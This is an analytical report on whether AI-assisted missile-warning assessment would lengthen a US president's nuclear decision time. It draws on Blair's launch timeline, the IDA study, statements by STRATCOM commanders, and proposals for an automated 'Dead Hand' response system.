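# Would faster machine assessment of a missile attack give leaders more time to decide on nuclear use?

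## How a missile warning becomes a decision for the president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications links, command posts and procedures through which a US president learns of a nuclear attack, consults advisers and gives orders about nuclear weapons. A long-range missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. If the president wants to launch American missiles before such an attack destroys them, detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president, deciding and sending the order must all happen within that half hour.

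Some officials at US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, and some outside analysts think software could free up part of that time. The software would fuse data, combining readings from several sensors or intelligence sources into one picture, to work out sooner what an attack consisted of. Others reply that the minutes are taken up by things software does not speed up, such as missile flight, radar confirmation, getting advisers on the line, and the human judgments along the way. Settling the disagreement requires knowing the sequence of steps, and in particular which steps have to wait for others.

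### From a hot plume to a reported attack

The government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024), lists "detection, warning, and attack characterization" as the first of NC3's five functions. Tactical warning is notice that missiles or aircraft are already on their way, as opposed to signs that someone is preparing an attack. Attack characterization follows, as analysts assess how many missiles there are, what type they are, where they came from, where they are aimed, and how sure the analysts are of these judgments. Faster software would shorten the sensor-to-assessment latency, which is the time from a sensor's first detection to a reported judgment on whether an attack is under way.

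Two kinds of sensor provide most of the warning of a ballistic missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, but only while the engines burn. Long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missiles themselves later, in mid-flight. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the radar network of the early 1960s gave commanders about fifteen minutes' warning, and satellites joined it only in the early 1970s.

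Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two independent sources that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack before the warning system treats it as real. The rule is needed because many things besides an attack can set off the satellites. Blair (2007), in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, listed space launches, missile tests, aircraft using afterburners, sunlight reflected from clouds and wildfires. Such events happened almost daily, and each time the warning crews had three minutes from the first data to give a preliminary assessment. A bright cloud can fool an infrared sensor, but it will not show up on radar as a flight of warheads. The rule also delays confirmation, because the radars cannot detect the missiles until they have climbed into view.

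In 2019 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied the whole process because Congress had asked how a president might get more time. Its team interviewed 33 specialists, among them retired commanders of Strategic Command. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, list three checks against a false alarm:

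1. Human analysts interpret the sensor data. They estimate the scope of the apparent attack and ask how plausible it is, given the international situation at the time.
2. The signal has to pass the two-source test of dual phenomenology.
3. Officials convene a conference to assess the threat, so that the overall judgment draws on several independent sources of information.

Chambers and colleagues add that the system has so far identified every false missile warning before it became a question for a president.

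### Who joins the call, and who decides

This report calls the conference in the third check a threat conference. It is an emergency voice or video call in which commanders, advisers and, if necessary, the president assess a warning and consider a response. There are several grades of conference, and according to Chambers and colleagues, any senior participant can call one, but only the most serious warnings bring in the president. Commanders and advisers usually talk among themselves first, and many conferences end at that stage because the warning turns out to be false. In 2019, participants still received information mainly by voice or video. The Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool, software that shows a leader the situation, the options or their consequences without choosing among them.

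Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and the decision does not require any adviser's agreement. The authority comes from the president's role as commander in chief under Article II of the Constitution, and it passes down the line of succession if the president dies or cannot act. Specialists say the nuclear command system must never permit nuclear use without the president's authorization (negative control) and must always permit use that the president has authorized (positive control).

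The president's decision would also be unusually specific. In most military operations a president sets objectives and leaves the execution to commanders, but here the president picks a particular course of action. When time is shortest, it would most likely come from the options that Strategic Command has planned in advance. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president "can take as much time as he or she needs". That is correct as a statement about authority, but one of the options is available only for a limited time.

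### Blair's timeline

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public account of the sequence, reconstructing minute by minute what would happen after a Russian missile launch. Bruce Blair served from 1972 to 1974 as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the land-based US force, and later studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
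|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles. |
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the hot plume and passes the data to the warning centres. |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence in the threat (none, medium or high) and brief their commanders. |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach. |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and makes a recommendation. |
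| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. Warning teams confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets. |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may confer with other advisers. |
| 17 to 20 | The president tells the Pentagon command centre which option to execute. The centre checks the president's identity by code, then formats and transmits the order. |
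| 20 to 22 | Launch crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals. |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos over a five-minute period. |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on the United States. |

Blair, a former launch officer, wrote this unofficial reconstruction some 45 years after he left the missile force. IDA put some of its own material in a classified annex, so outsiders have to rely largely on accounts like this one. Blair opposed launch under attack, the option to fire land-based missiles after sensors detect an enemy launch and before the enemy warheads arrive, and he campaigned for taking missiles off high alert. He allows the president more time than some other analysts do, although a critic of launch under attack might be expected to allow less.

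The table shows that, in Blair's account, officials call the president on the basis of satellite data, and radar confirmation arrives while the president is already weighing a response. IDA's list of checks suggests that confirmation comes before the call. The two accounts may be compatible if a conference can begin on one source while the firm judgment waits for two, but a president who took the call at minute nine would not yet have the confirmation that the rule requires.

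The sequence also covers only ballistic missiles. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. In his schedule, US submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, so only the silo missiles have to launch before the incoming missiles arrive.

Chambers and colleagues object in general to portraying this process as a straight line. They think officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and that an order to use nuclear weapons is one possible outcome, with no presumption in its favour. The objection is strongest for a crisis that lasts hours or days. When missiles are half an hour away, officials have little time to go back and forth, so Blair's linear timeline is probably a fair approximation. It still describes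 only the case in which the president chooses to launch. If the president declines or waits, it stops applying at minute 17.

### Two to three minutes, or seven?

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" left to weigh options. Blair's 2019 schedule allows seven minutes for the president to deliberate. In 2007, Blair wrote that the window was typically twelve minutes, and much shorter in extreme conditions.

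Lewis's figure is the thirty minutes minus the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm, and the time needed to physically launch the missiles. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), an earlier version of the same page, lists both deductions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which hosts the page, notes that it has not independently verified the material, so this too is an expert's estimate, with no more official backing than Blair's.

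Much of the gap between Blair's and Lewis's estimates could come from when each man starts counting the president's time. If it begins only once radar has confirmed the attack, Blair's schedule leaves about two minutes, from minute 15 to the order at minute 17, which is close to Lewis's result. Blair's seven minutes include time the president spends considering a warning that the radars have not yet finished confirming. His older figure of twelve minutes seems to cover the whole period from the first call to the order, though he does not say so.

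Estimates also differ on how late the president can decide, because they allow different amounts of time for launching the missiles. Blair allows ten minutes between the president's decision and the last missile's departure. War on the Rocks reports that planners assumed the missiles needed at least five minutes to get away, which left 25 minutes for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. A difference of a few minutes in that assumption is as large as Lewis's entire estimate.

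Decision time here means the minutes between the president's first briefing and the last moment at which an order could still be carried out. Officials often prefer the looser phrase "decision space", which covers the time, information and options open to a leader, so when they promise to enlarge it they may not be promising more minutes. Speeding up one step gains little or nothing if another step is the binding constraint, the one that limits the final result. For example, a quicker reading of satellite data would gain little for a president who will not act until radars confirm the attack, but it might gain more for one willing to act on satellite data alone.

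### Why there is a clock

Flight time creates a deadline only because some of a country's missiles sit in silos, where an attack could destroy them. Chambers and colleagues list three conditions under which a government would feel pressed to fire its forces before losing them: it has warning that they are under threat, it cannot move them to safety, and it has the means to order and carry out a strike in the time left. Submarines on patrol almost never meet the first condition, because an enemy has to find them before it can threaten them. Bombers can take off, so they don't meet the second, but missiles in silos meet all three.

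A missile also cannot be recalled after launch. Around 1960, when the first long-range missiles were entering service, analysts for the National Security Council noted that commanders could recall a bomber after a mistaken warning. They doubted that the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive remembered Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, furiously telling an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if surviving an attack took 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

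The opposite view won in 1979, when the Carter administration put launch under attack into the nuclear war plan. Its supporters argued that the option would deter a Soviet attack on American missile silos, because Soviet planners could not count on destroying the missiles before they were launched. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, had made this argument as early as 1970. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, wanted the option cancelled. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile force was under attack, and he pointed out that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. Chambers and colleagues agree with Brown. They argue that the capability makes Russia less confident that it could disarm the United States or control what followed, and they advise keeping it.

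The pressure to decide quickly depends on the size of the attack. If an attack targeted only a few silos, hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers, so the president would have little reason to hurry. Chambers and colleagues expect serious pressure only from a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely.

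A second reason for urgency, apart from the threat to silos, is that an attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about half the time a land-based one takes, before much of Blair's sequence had taken place. General Joseph Ralston, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Blair that even taking the missiles off alert would not remove the pressure for a quick decision, because the command system would work far less reliably after a first strike. If Ralston was right, some of that pressure would remain even if there were no silo missiles.

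### The official position

The United States keeps launch under attack as an option, but its stated policy is not to rely on it. Critics often call the same thing "launch on warning". During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, although the Air Force command that ran the missiles used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited until officers had confirmation. In the early 1980s President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States would not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner". The directive was also meant to leave Soviet planners uncertain about what the Americans would do.

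Later administrations kept to this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration confirmed in its 2022 policies that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, because US forces can withstand an initial strike. The Congressional Research Service (2021) said a president could delay a response, since bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive.

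In October 2007 a US diplomat told a United Nations committee that American forces were set up to give the president "maximum decision time and flexibility". Blair called the claim "patently wrong". He quoted General George Lee Butler, who had commanded the strategic forces in the 1990s, as saying that the command system "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a government can sincerely intend not to depend on a fast launch and still maintain procedures, scripts and drills that make a fast launch the easiest choice in the moment.

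No change to the policy has become public in 2025 or 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations had suggested that the Trump administration might restate or reform it in a new National Defense Strategy, but the strategy released in January 2026 largely avoided details of nuclear policy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026). Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that the administration was not conducting another nuclear posture review. It is instead revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the revisions would put more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less on destroying an enemy's nuclear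 forces before it can use them.

Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, also confirmed that declaratory policy will not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Declaratory policy is what the government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Their assurance does not fully cover launch under attack, which also depends on war plans and procedures. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley have requested a classified briefing on the review. For now, the 2022 position appears to remain in place by default.

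Colby also said he fears a regional war that turns nuclear more than a surprise mass attack on the United States. Chambers and colleagues had ranked the dangers similarly. They expected a president in a regional war to feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, so saving a few minutes on missile warning would matter much less.

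## The case that faster machine assessment gives leaders more time

Faster assessment could give the president more time to decide because warning crews have to judge what the sensors have detected before anyone calls the president. The deadline for launching the silo missiles doesn't depend on how quickly the crews work, so if software let them finish a minute sooner, the call could go out a minute sooner and the president would have an extra minute. Lewis thinks the president has at best two or three minutes to weigh the options, so one more would add at least a third to that time.

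Officials and analysts have made three different claims about what such software would do, and press reports tend to blend them. The claim that the president would have more minutes before the deadline comes mainly from outside analysts. Officials have mostly promised that Strategic Command could prepare response options in minutes instead of hours, or that leaders would get a clearer picture of the attack in the same time. Software could do either of these without adding to the president's half hour.

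### General Cotton's speech

General Anthony Cotton led Strategic Command from December 2022 to December 2025 and spoke publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command several times in 2024. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) told people who build and run military networks that advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently". He insisted that a human must always make the decision. He said his command was already developing AI-enabled decision-support tools so that leaders could respond in "complex, time-sensitive scenarios".

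Much of Cotton's case was about data. Strategic Command still struggled to use everything it collected, because different systems stored data in incompatible formats, new software waited a long time for permission to run on military networks, and staff typed information in by hand. Cotton wanted agencies to treat their data as belonging to the whole government, because leaders might otherwise have to make decisions with incomplete or contradictory information. He thought machines could take over much of the manual entry and analysis, and display the results in time for urgent decisions.

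This is a plausible account of where a large organization loses time. Cotton's predecessor, Admiral Charles Richard, testified to Congress that NC3 has more than 200 separate elements, and staff who must carry information between that many systems will be slow. But Cotton did not say how much of the delay occurs in missile warning. The crews who watch for launches use a small set of dedicated sensors, so they may be delayed much less than planners and intelligence staff.

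He also wanted speed because, he argued, superior information technology strengthens deterrence by making an adversary less sure of what would happen in a war. On this view, faster assessment would be worth having even if it gave the president no extra time.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the speech, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Cotton said AI could help give leaders more "decision space". This sounds closer to a claim about minutes, but the phrase does not appear in the official transcript. Cotton may have used it in conversation afterwards, or the reporter may have been thinking of "decision advantage", which Cotton used four times. The two terms are easy to confuse, but they can imply opposite things about time, because a commander can gain an advantage over an opponent by deciding sooner, without having any longer to think.

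The magazine also merged two of Cotton's sentences. In the transcript, he says that "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop", and then begins a new sentence about what it would take to adopt AI widely. In the magazine's version, he seems to want human control as a means of getting AI adopted. According to the same article, Richard and an earlier commander, General John Hyten, had also addressed modernizing NC3.

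### Options in minutes instead of hours

Cotton did compare minutes with hours a month after the speech, when he took questions at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he imagines being told what a president wants done. He says he would much rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and come back with some options than reply that he needed "a couple of hours" to work out how to do it.

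Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* summarized this as a wish to give the president options in minutes, not hours. The summary is accurate but omits the president's request, so a reader could easily assume that Cotton was talking about a missile attack. He almost certainly wasn't, because an answer that took two hours would arrive long after an attack was over. In Blair's schedule, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options in about a minute, which is possible only because planners have prepared them in advance.

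The tool Cotton described would help most when a president wanted an option that the existing plans did not contain. That could easily happen in a regional war, where the president would probably have hours or days to respond, and cutting two hours of planning to a few minutes would be a great improvement. But the tool speeds up planning, which follows the assessment. It would not save the same time when the president has only half an hour, because nobody does two hours of planning in that case.

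Cotton said AI could also "shave a lot of time off" the work of turning surveillance and reconnaissance data into intelligence products and tracking the status of his own forces. Faster tracking might help a little during an attack, since he would need to know which forces were available before recommending an option. His interviewer, Kari Bingen, described such tasks as mundane and labour-intensive, and Cotton agreed.

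Some people had taken his October speech to mean that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision. He said that was "absolutely not" what he had said. He joked that Strategic Command did not have, and never would have, a computer like the one that controls the missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*. A few days earlier, President Biden and President Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

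### A clearer picture in the same time

In August 2024, before either of these events, Cotton briefed reporters at his command's annual deterrence conference. The Washington Times (2024) reported him as saying that AI could give human decision-makers valuable tools for analysing large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. The reported remarks are about the volume of data and don't mention saving time. At CSIS he said that terabytes of data would "otherwise hit the floor" because his staff could not process them. Better software could let the same people use more of what the sensors collect, but they might take just as long to analyse it.

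His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has made a similar case for missile warning itself. Before his confirmation in 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him in writing what role non-traditional sensors, meaning those the warning system was not built around, should play in it. Correll replied in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that real-time data from more sources would improve "the accuracy and relevance of threat warnings", so that commanders could give national leaders better-informed advice.

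Correll did not say the warnings would come sooner. US Space Command, the military command for space operations, already runs a system that fuses data from the existing warning sensors, according to the committee's questions. Additional sources would give that system more data to reconcile, so without faster software his improvement could lengthen the assessment.

A clearer picture might still give a president more time to decide. A president who has three minutes and spends the first asking how sure everyone is has two left for the decision. If the briefing began with that information, the president would have more of the three minutes to decide, although the deadline would not move. This is probably the best way to connect Correll's claim with the claim that leaders would gain time, but he has not made the connection himself.

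At his hearing, Correll named four threats that the command system has to withstand: cyberattack, attacks on American satellites, interference with the radio spectrum, and new kinds of missile that are hard to detect (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, 2025). Each is a reason to draw on more and different sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, a report on the December 2025 ceremony at which he took command, quotes him on using "data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage".

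At Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, Correll said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized NC3. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reported his view that military success would depend on integration, not innovation alone. He did not promise the president more time to decide in any of these remarks. He also told the committee that it was "critical" to keep the silo missiles, which create the deadline, at their current level of alert.

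### The analysts who promise more minutes

Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London research institute, writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning systems could reduce the danger "by allowing leaders more time to make decisions and to de-escalate". Her reason is that an AI model can recognize patterns faster than a person and analyse the data more comprehensively.

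By the end of the article, Messmer says more cautiously that if AI can extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. She worries that a model might report an attack that was not happening, and notes that very little data exists from real nuclear crises to train one on. She also distinguishes rule-based systems, whose results people can reproduce, from neural networks, which find patterns in ways that are hard to explain. The speed she hopes for comes from pattern recognition, which she associates with neural networks, so the same technology is the source of both the benefit and her main worry.

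Higgins (2025) makes much the same claim in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group where he was an intern. He says that AI tools could give leaders relevant information quickly and accurately, "granting more time to make critical decisions". He also says that leaders may have less than twenty minutes after a launch is detected to decide whether to retaliate. This is far longer than Blair's or Lewis's estimate, probably because Higgins includes the assessment and the call to the president as well as the president's own deliberation. He describes the United States as having a launch-on-warning policy, although its stated policy is not to rely on that option.

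Higgins raises a problem that most proponents don't address. If several countries automate their warning systems to keep up with one another, they may all respond faster, leaving everyone with less time than before. He therefore wants AI to support the decision process "but not necessarily speed it up". In his version of the argument, a government gains time only if it deliberately preserves the time that automation saves.

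Neither Messmer nor Higgins estimates how many minutes a leader would gain or cites a test on missile-warning data. Their short policy articles reason from what AI does well in general. They hope that a leader with more time to think would be better able to spot a false alarm or calm a crisis, whereas the officials, Cotton and Correll, talk about an advantage over adversaries.

### Lowther and McGiffin's automated response

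In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, agree that leaders are short of time and think the shortage is getting worse, a problem they call "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Other new weapons can hide their targets until the last seconds of flight or fly low enough to avoid radar.

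They consider four ways out:

1. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways, and decide on its response afterwards. Many Americans would die in the first strike, and their leaders might be among them.
2. It could improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack looked imminent.
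3. It could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate.
4. It could build an NC3 system based on AI, with responses that the president had approved in advance.

The first of these would largely remove the deadline, so a president would no longer need faster assessment to get more time. The fourth, which gave the article its title, is an AI system that would detect an attack, match it to an approved response, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin compare it with Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which could launch the remaining missiles if the leadership had activated it and then lost contact with its forces. Their system would go further by choosing the response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

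They were more tentative than the title suggests. They wrote that such a system "may be necessary", called AI "no panacea", and said their primary concern was not which option the country chose. They also expected little from faster assessment on its own. They thought AI that helped people detect an attack and match it to a plan might ease the shortage of time "to a small degree", but that a president with at most six minutes to decide would still face a fundamental problem.

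Blair's schedule allows three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning crews' first report, and the president's briefing begins at minute nine. If the assessment took no time, the briefing could begin at minute six, which is too late for a missile that strikes after six minutes. Someone who believes that such weapons are the main danger therefore has good reason to consider options other than faster assessment, including automating the response.

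A reply that War on the Rocks also published complained that the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons had sunk to "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets", and asked for a more reasoned one. Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin returned with a more detailed and more confident version, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They now proposed that a newly elected president should sit down with advisers in peacetime, go through a range of possible attacks, and choose a preferred response to each. The system could then run in either of two modes:

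- In manual mode it would process warning data faster than the present system does, and show the president the option closest to the one chosen in advance. The president would still decide.
- In automatic mode it would match the attack to the closest chosen response and authorize the launch itself. A president could switch to this mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack.

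Manual mode supports the case for more decision time, and it is a stronger proposal than Messmer's or Higgins's because it would shorten both the assessment and the choice among options. Automatic mode would give the president no extra time during an attack, because the president would already have chosen the nuclear responses. Lowther and McGiffin concede that many people will find it implausible that a president would choose them in advance.

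### The argument in five premises

For faster assessment to give a leader more time to think, five things have to be true:

1. The missiles' flight time is fixed.
2. Assessment takes up a substantial part of it.
3. Machines can shorten the assessment.
4. The time saved passes to the leader.
5. The leader uses it to deliberate.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that a given missile leaves a fixed amount of time before it hits. Lowther and McGiffin add that newer weapons leave less time, which makes each minute saved more valuable but may mean there are fewer minutes to save.

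Proponents mostly assume that assessment takes up a substantial share of the missile's flight time. They describe assessment as slow or overloaded without saying how many minutes it takes. Blair puts the crews' first assessment at three minutes, a modest share of the flight. The share becomes substantial only if one also counts the wait for radar confirmation.

They argued mostly for the third premise. Cotton identified delays that better software could plausibly remove, and Messmer pointed to the speed of pattern recognition. Lowther and McGiffin gave the most specific example, an algorithm that judges whether a heat signature comes from a long-range missile, and noted that the present warning system already collects plenty of data to train one. These are good reasons to expect some time to be saved, though none of them reports having measured it.

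Lowther and McGiffin's own safeguard might also limit the time saved. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a person would have to step in unless they all agreed. The system would therefore be fastest on clear signals, which human crews probably judge fairly quickly already, and people would still have to assess the ambiguous ones.

The fourth premise gets very little defence. Messmer and Higgins move from faster analysis to more time for leaders within a sentence or two, without addressing the steps between the warning crew and the president. Lowther and McGiffin want to keep dual phenomenology, which requires a second type of sensor to confirm an attack, so even in their design any minutes saved on the satellite data would only give the president more time to consider an unconfirmed warning.

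The proponents disagree about the fifth premise, that leaders would use the extra time to decide carefully and to de-escalate. Messmer assumes it, whereas Higgins treats it as something governments ought to ensure. Cotton said he wanted "faster and better decisions", but leaders who decide faster give up some of the time that faster assessment saves.

Lowther and McGiffin would have the president do much of the deliberating before a crisis. A president who has never practised for an attack, and who may be on the way to a bunker or an aircraft, is unlikely to reason well in a few minutes. Calm discussion with advisers beforehand might produce a better decision than any number of minutes saved during an attack. But the president would be choosing without knowing what the real crisis would look like, and could not reconsider when it came if the system were in automatic mode.

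## The case that the time is lost elsewhere

Critics of the software argument generally don't dispute that a machine can analyse sensor data quickly, but they doubt that slow analysis is the main reason a president would be short of time. Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, said in an interview quoted by Lewis that the launch system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", and not for debating the decision. If he is right, the procedure would still hurry everyone towards an answer even if the warning centre saved a minute. The critics would rather prepare the advisers better, protect the forces so that a president can wait, or change what the president has to decide in the first half hour.

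### What Congress asked for

IDA delivered the most thorough public study of the problem in June 2019. Congress had ordered it the previous August in the annual defence authorization act. The House of Representatives first wanted a study on reducing the role of launch under attack in nuclear planning, but after negotiations with the Senate, the final law required a study of "options to increase the time the President has to make a decision". The new wording covered the whole process and allowed the researchers to answer without questioning launch under attack.

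Chambers and colleagues found two different worries behind the request. Some people feared that a president would launch missiles because of a false alarm. Others feared that after a real nuclear attack, a president in a hurry would choose a bad response or fail to choose one in time. The team identified four ways to relieve the pressure:

1. Give leaders more time to gather information and deliberate.
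2. Help them make better use of the time they have.
3. Reduce the need to decide quickly.
4. Remove the option of deciding quickly.

Most of IDA's recommendations would help leaders use their time well or give them less reason to hurry, rather than give them more time. Chambers and colleagues also warn that relieving time pressure is only a means to better decisions, because leaders can misjudge a situation through bad assumptions, groupthink or too much information, however long they have.

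A nuclear decision can be divided into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force, which means getting the president's order to the crews who would carry it out. The missile-warning crews do only part of the work in the first phase. The assessment also draws on intelligence reports, news from commanders in the field and the condition of American forces, though these are harder to include when there is less time.

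After their interviews, the researchers held a workshop and tried out their ideas in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined crisis. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. Their ranking of the options is therefore the judgment of well-informed people, and the unclassified study does not measure how many minutes each option would save.

### "Only additional seconds or minutes"

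Chambers and colleagues conclude that in a large missile attack "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time limits the time available. Existing satellites and radars already detect such an attack well in peacetime. The team therefore thought the Pentagon could choose new warning sensors mainly for their value to intelligence, conventional operations and missile defence. For nuclear warning, they thought it could prioritise fewer false alarms over faster alerts.

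They make an exception for an attack on the country's leaders. A cruise missile launched offshore, or a hypersonic glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target, could strike Washington, and the warning sensors are poorly placed to detect either. Extra minutes might let the president escape, and a president who expected to survive would feel less pressure to order a launch before the weapon hit. But the delay here comes from sensors that detect the weapon late, if at all. Better sensors would probably help more than faster analysis, although they also suggest making more use of data from existing sensors.

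IDA's verdict weakens the case for software less than it seems to, partly because "seconds or minutes" is a wide range. If Lewis is right that a president has two or three minutes to weigh options, a few more seconds would make no difference, but two more minutes would nearly double the time. The verdict also concerns detection, while software is supposed to speed up the next step, in which crews judge what the sensors have detected. Crews would have to make that judgment even with a perfect sensor. The team also objects that many upgrades to tactical warning are expensive for the little time they would add, but this is a stronger argument against new satellites than against software that analyses data the military already collects.

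The team also accepts the proponents' mechanism. They write that time saved in sensing could go to consulting advisers and assessing courses of action, and that a good visual display could free up decision time by helping a president understand the situation sooner. But like Messmer and Higgins, they do not explain how a minute saved by the warning crews would give the president more time.

### What IDA ranked higher

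Chambers and colleagues expected a better decision process and better-prepared advisers to bring the most benefit at the lowest cost. They also prioritized forces and communications that could survive an attack, because a president who trusts communications with the forces has less reason to hurry.

The present NC3 system is best suited to the attack that Cold War planners feared, a massive, quick strike by missiles and bombers. The team thought a long conventional war was more likely, in which Russia or China would attack satellites and computer networks before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Such a war might also damage the warning sensors, so the assessment software could have the least data when a disarming strike was most likely.

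Making the land-based missiles mobile would be the most direct way to protect them. The Obama administration considered this as a way to give presidents more time, but decided to replace the existing silo missile with another silo-based one. Chambers and colleagues thought making the replacement mobile would be costly, disruptive and politically difficult, but they still advised designing it so that a mobile version remained possible.

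They also wanted better warning that an adversary was preparing an attack. Analysts might intercept orders or notice unusual movements of nuclear forces, provided they knew what normal activity looked like. During the Cold War, watch teams tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet forces every day, but the government has paid less attention to this since. With earlier notice, officials could begin developing and discussing options before any missile was in the air. Analysts could misread the signs, but the team thought a false alarm would do limited harm because it would prompt planning rather than a launch.

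They also proposed faster assessment after an attack, especially a limited nuclear strike in a regional war. The president would want to know what had been hit, what the adversary intended, and how allies were reacting. If officials agreed in advance on what information they would need and how soon, they could gather it faster and leave more time to choose a response.

The team judged that earlier warning and better post-attack assessment could add more decision time than new equipment for tactical warning. Software might help with both. Cotton's complaint that his staff could not process all their surveillance data probably applies more to earlier warning than to missile warning, since spotting unusual activity over several days means searching a great deal of data.

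### Why IDA would keep the prompt option

Although Chambers and colleagues write about time pressure, they advise against giving up prompt launch, the option that creates the tightest deadline. They reject three ways the government could do so: renouncing it privately, renouncing it publicly, or "de-alerting" the missiles, which means physically altering them so that nobody could launch them for hours or days.

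De-alerting could cause a race in a crisis, because the United States would want to make its missiles ready again and Russia would have a reason to attack before it finished. The Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review raised this danger. Crews who no longer trained for immediate launch might also lose proficiency and make mistakes when the missiles returned to alert. In 2009, a bipartisan commission led by the former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger rejected de-alerting and recommended giving both the American and Russian presidents more decision time and information instead.

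These objections do not apply to a government that keeps its missiles ready but renounces launching them on warning. The team's main argument against that policy is that it would weaken deterrence, and that even a private change would do so if it leaked. The team also thinks Russia is deterred partly because an American president with minutes to decide and hundreds of weapons available might retaliate on a huge scale. This view is in tension with the purpose of the study, because if the president's haste helps to deter Russia, giving the president more time might weaken deterrence slightly.

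### An order that can be taken back

Three months after IDA delivered its study, retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed a way to relieve the pressure without giving up prompt launch. He had led NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) writes that presidents think they must either launch immediately or do nothing. He would add a third choice, which he calls "decide under attack".

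The president would order a response, but submarines, any surviving silo missiles, and bombers that had taken off at the first warning would wait a few hours before carrying it out. If the warning proved false, no warheads would have landed, communications would still work, and the president could cancel the order before any weapon was fired. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order.

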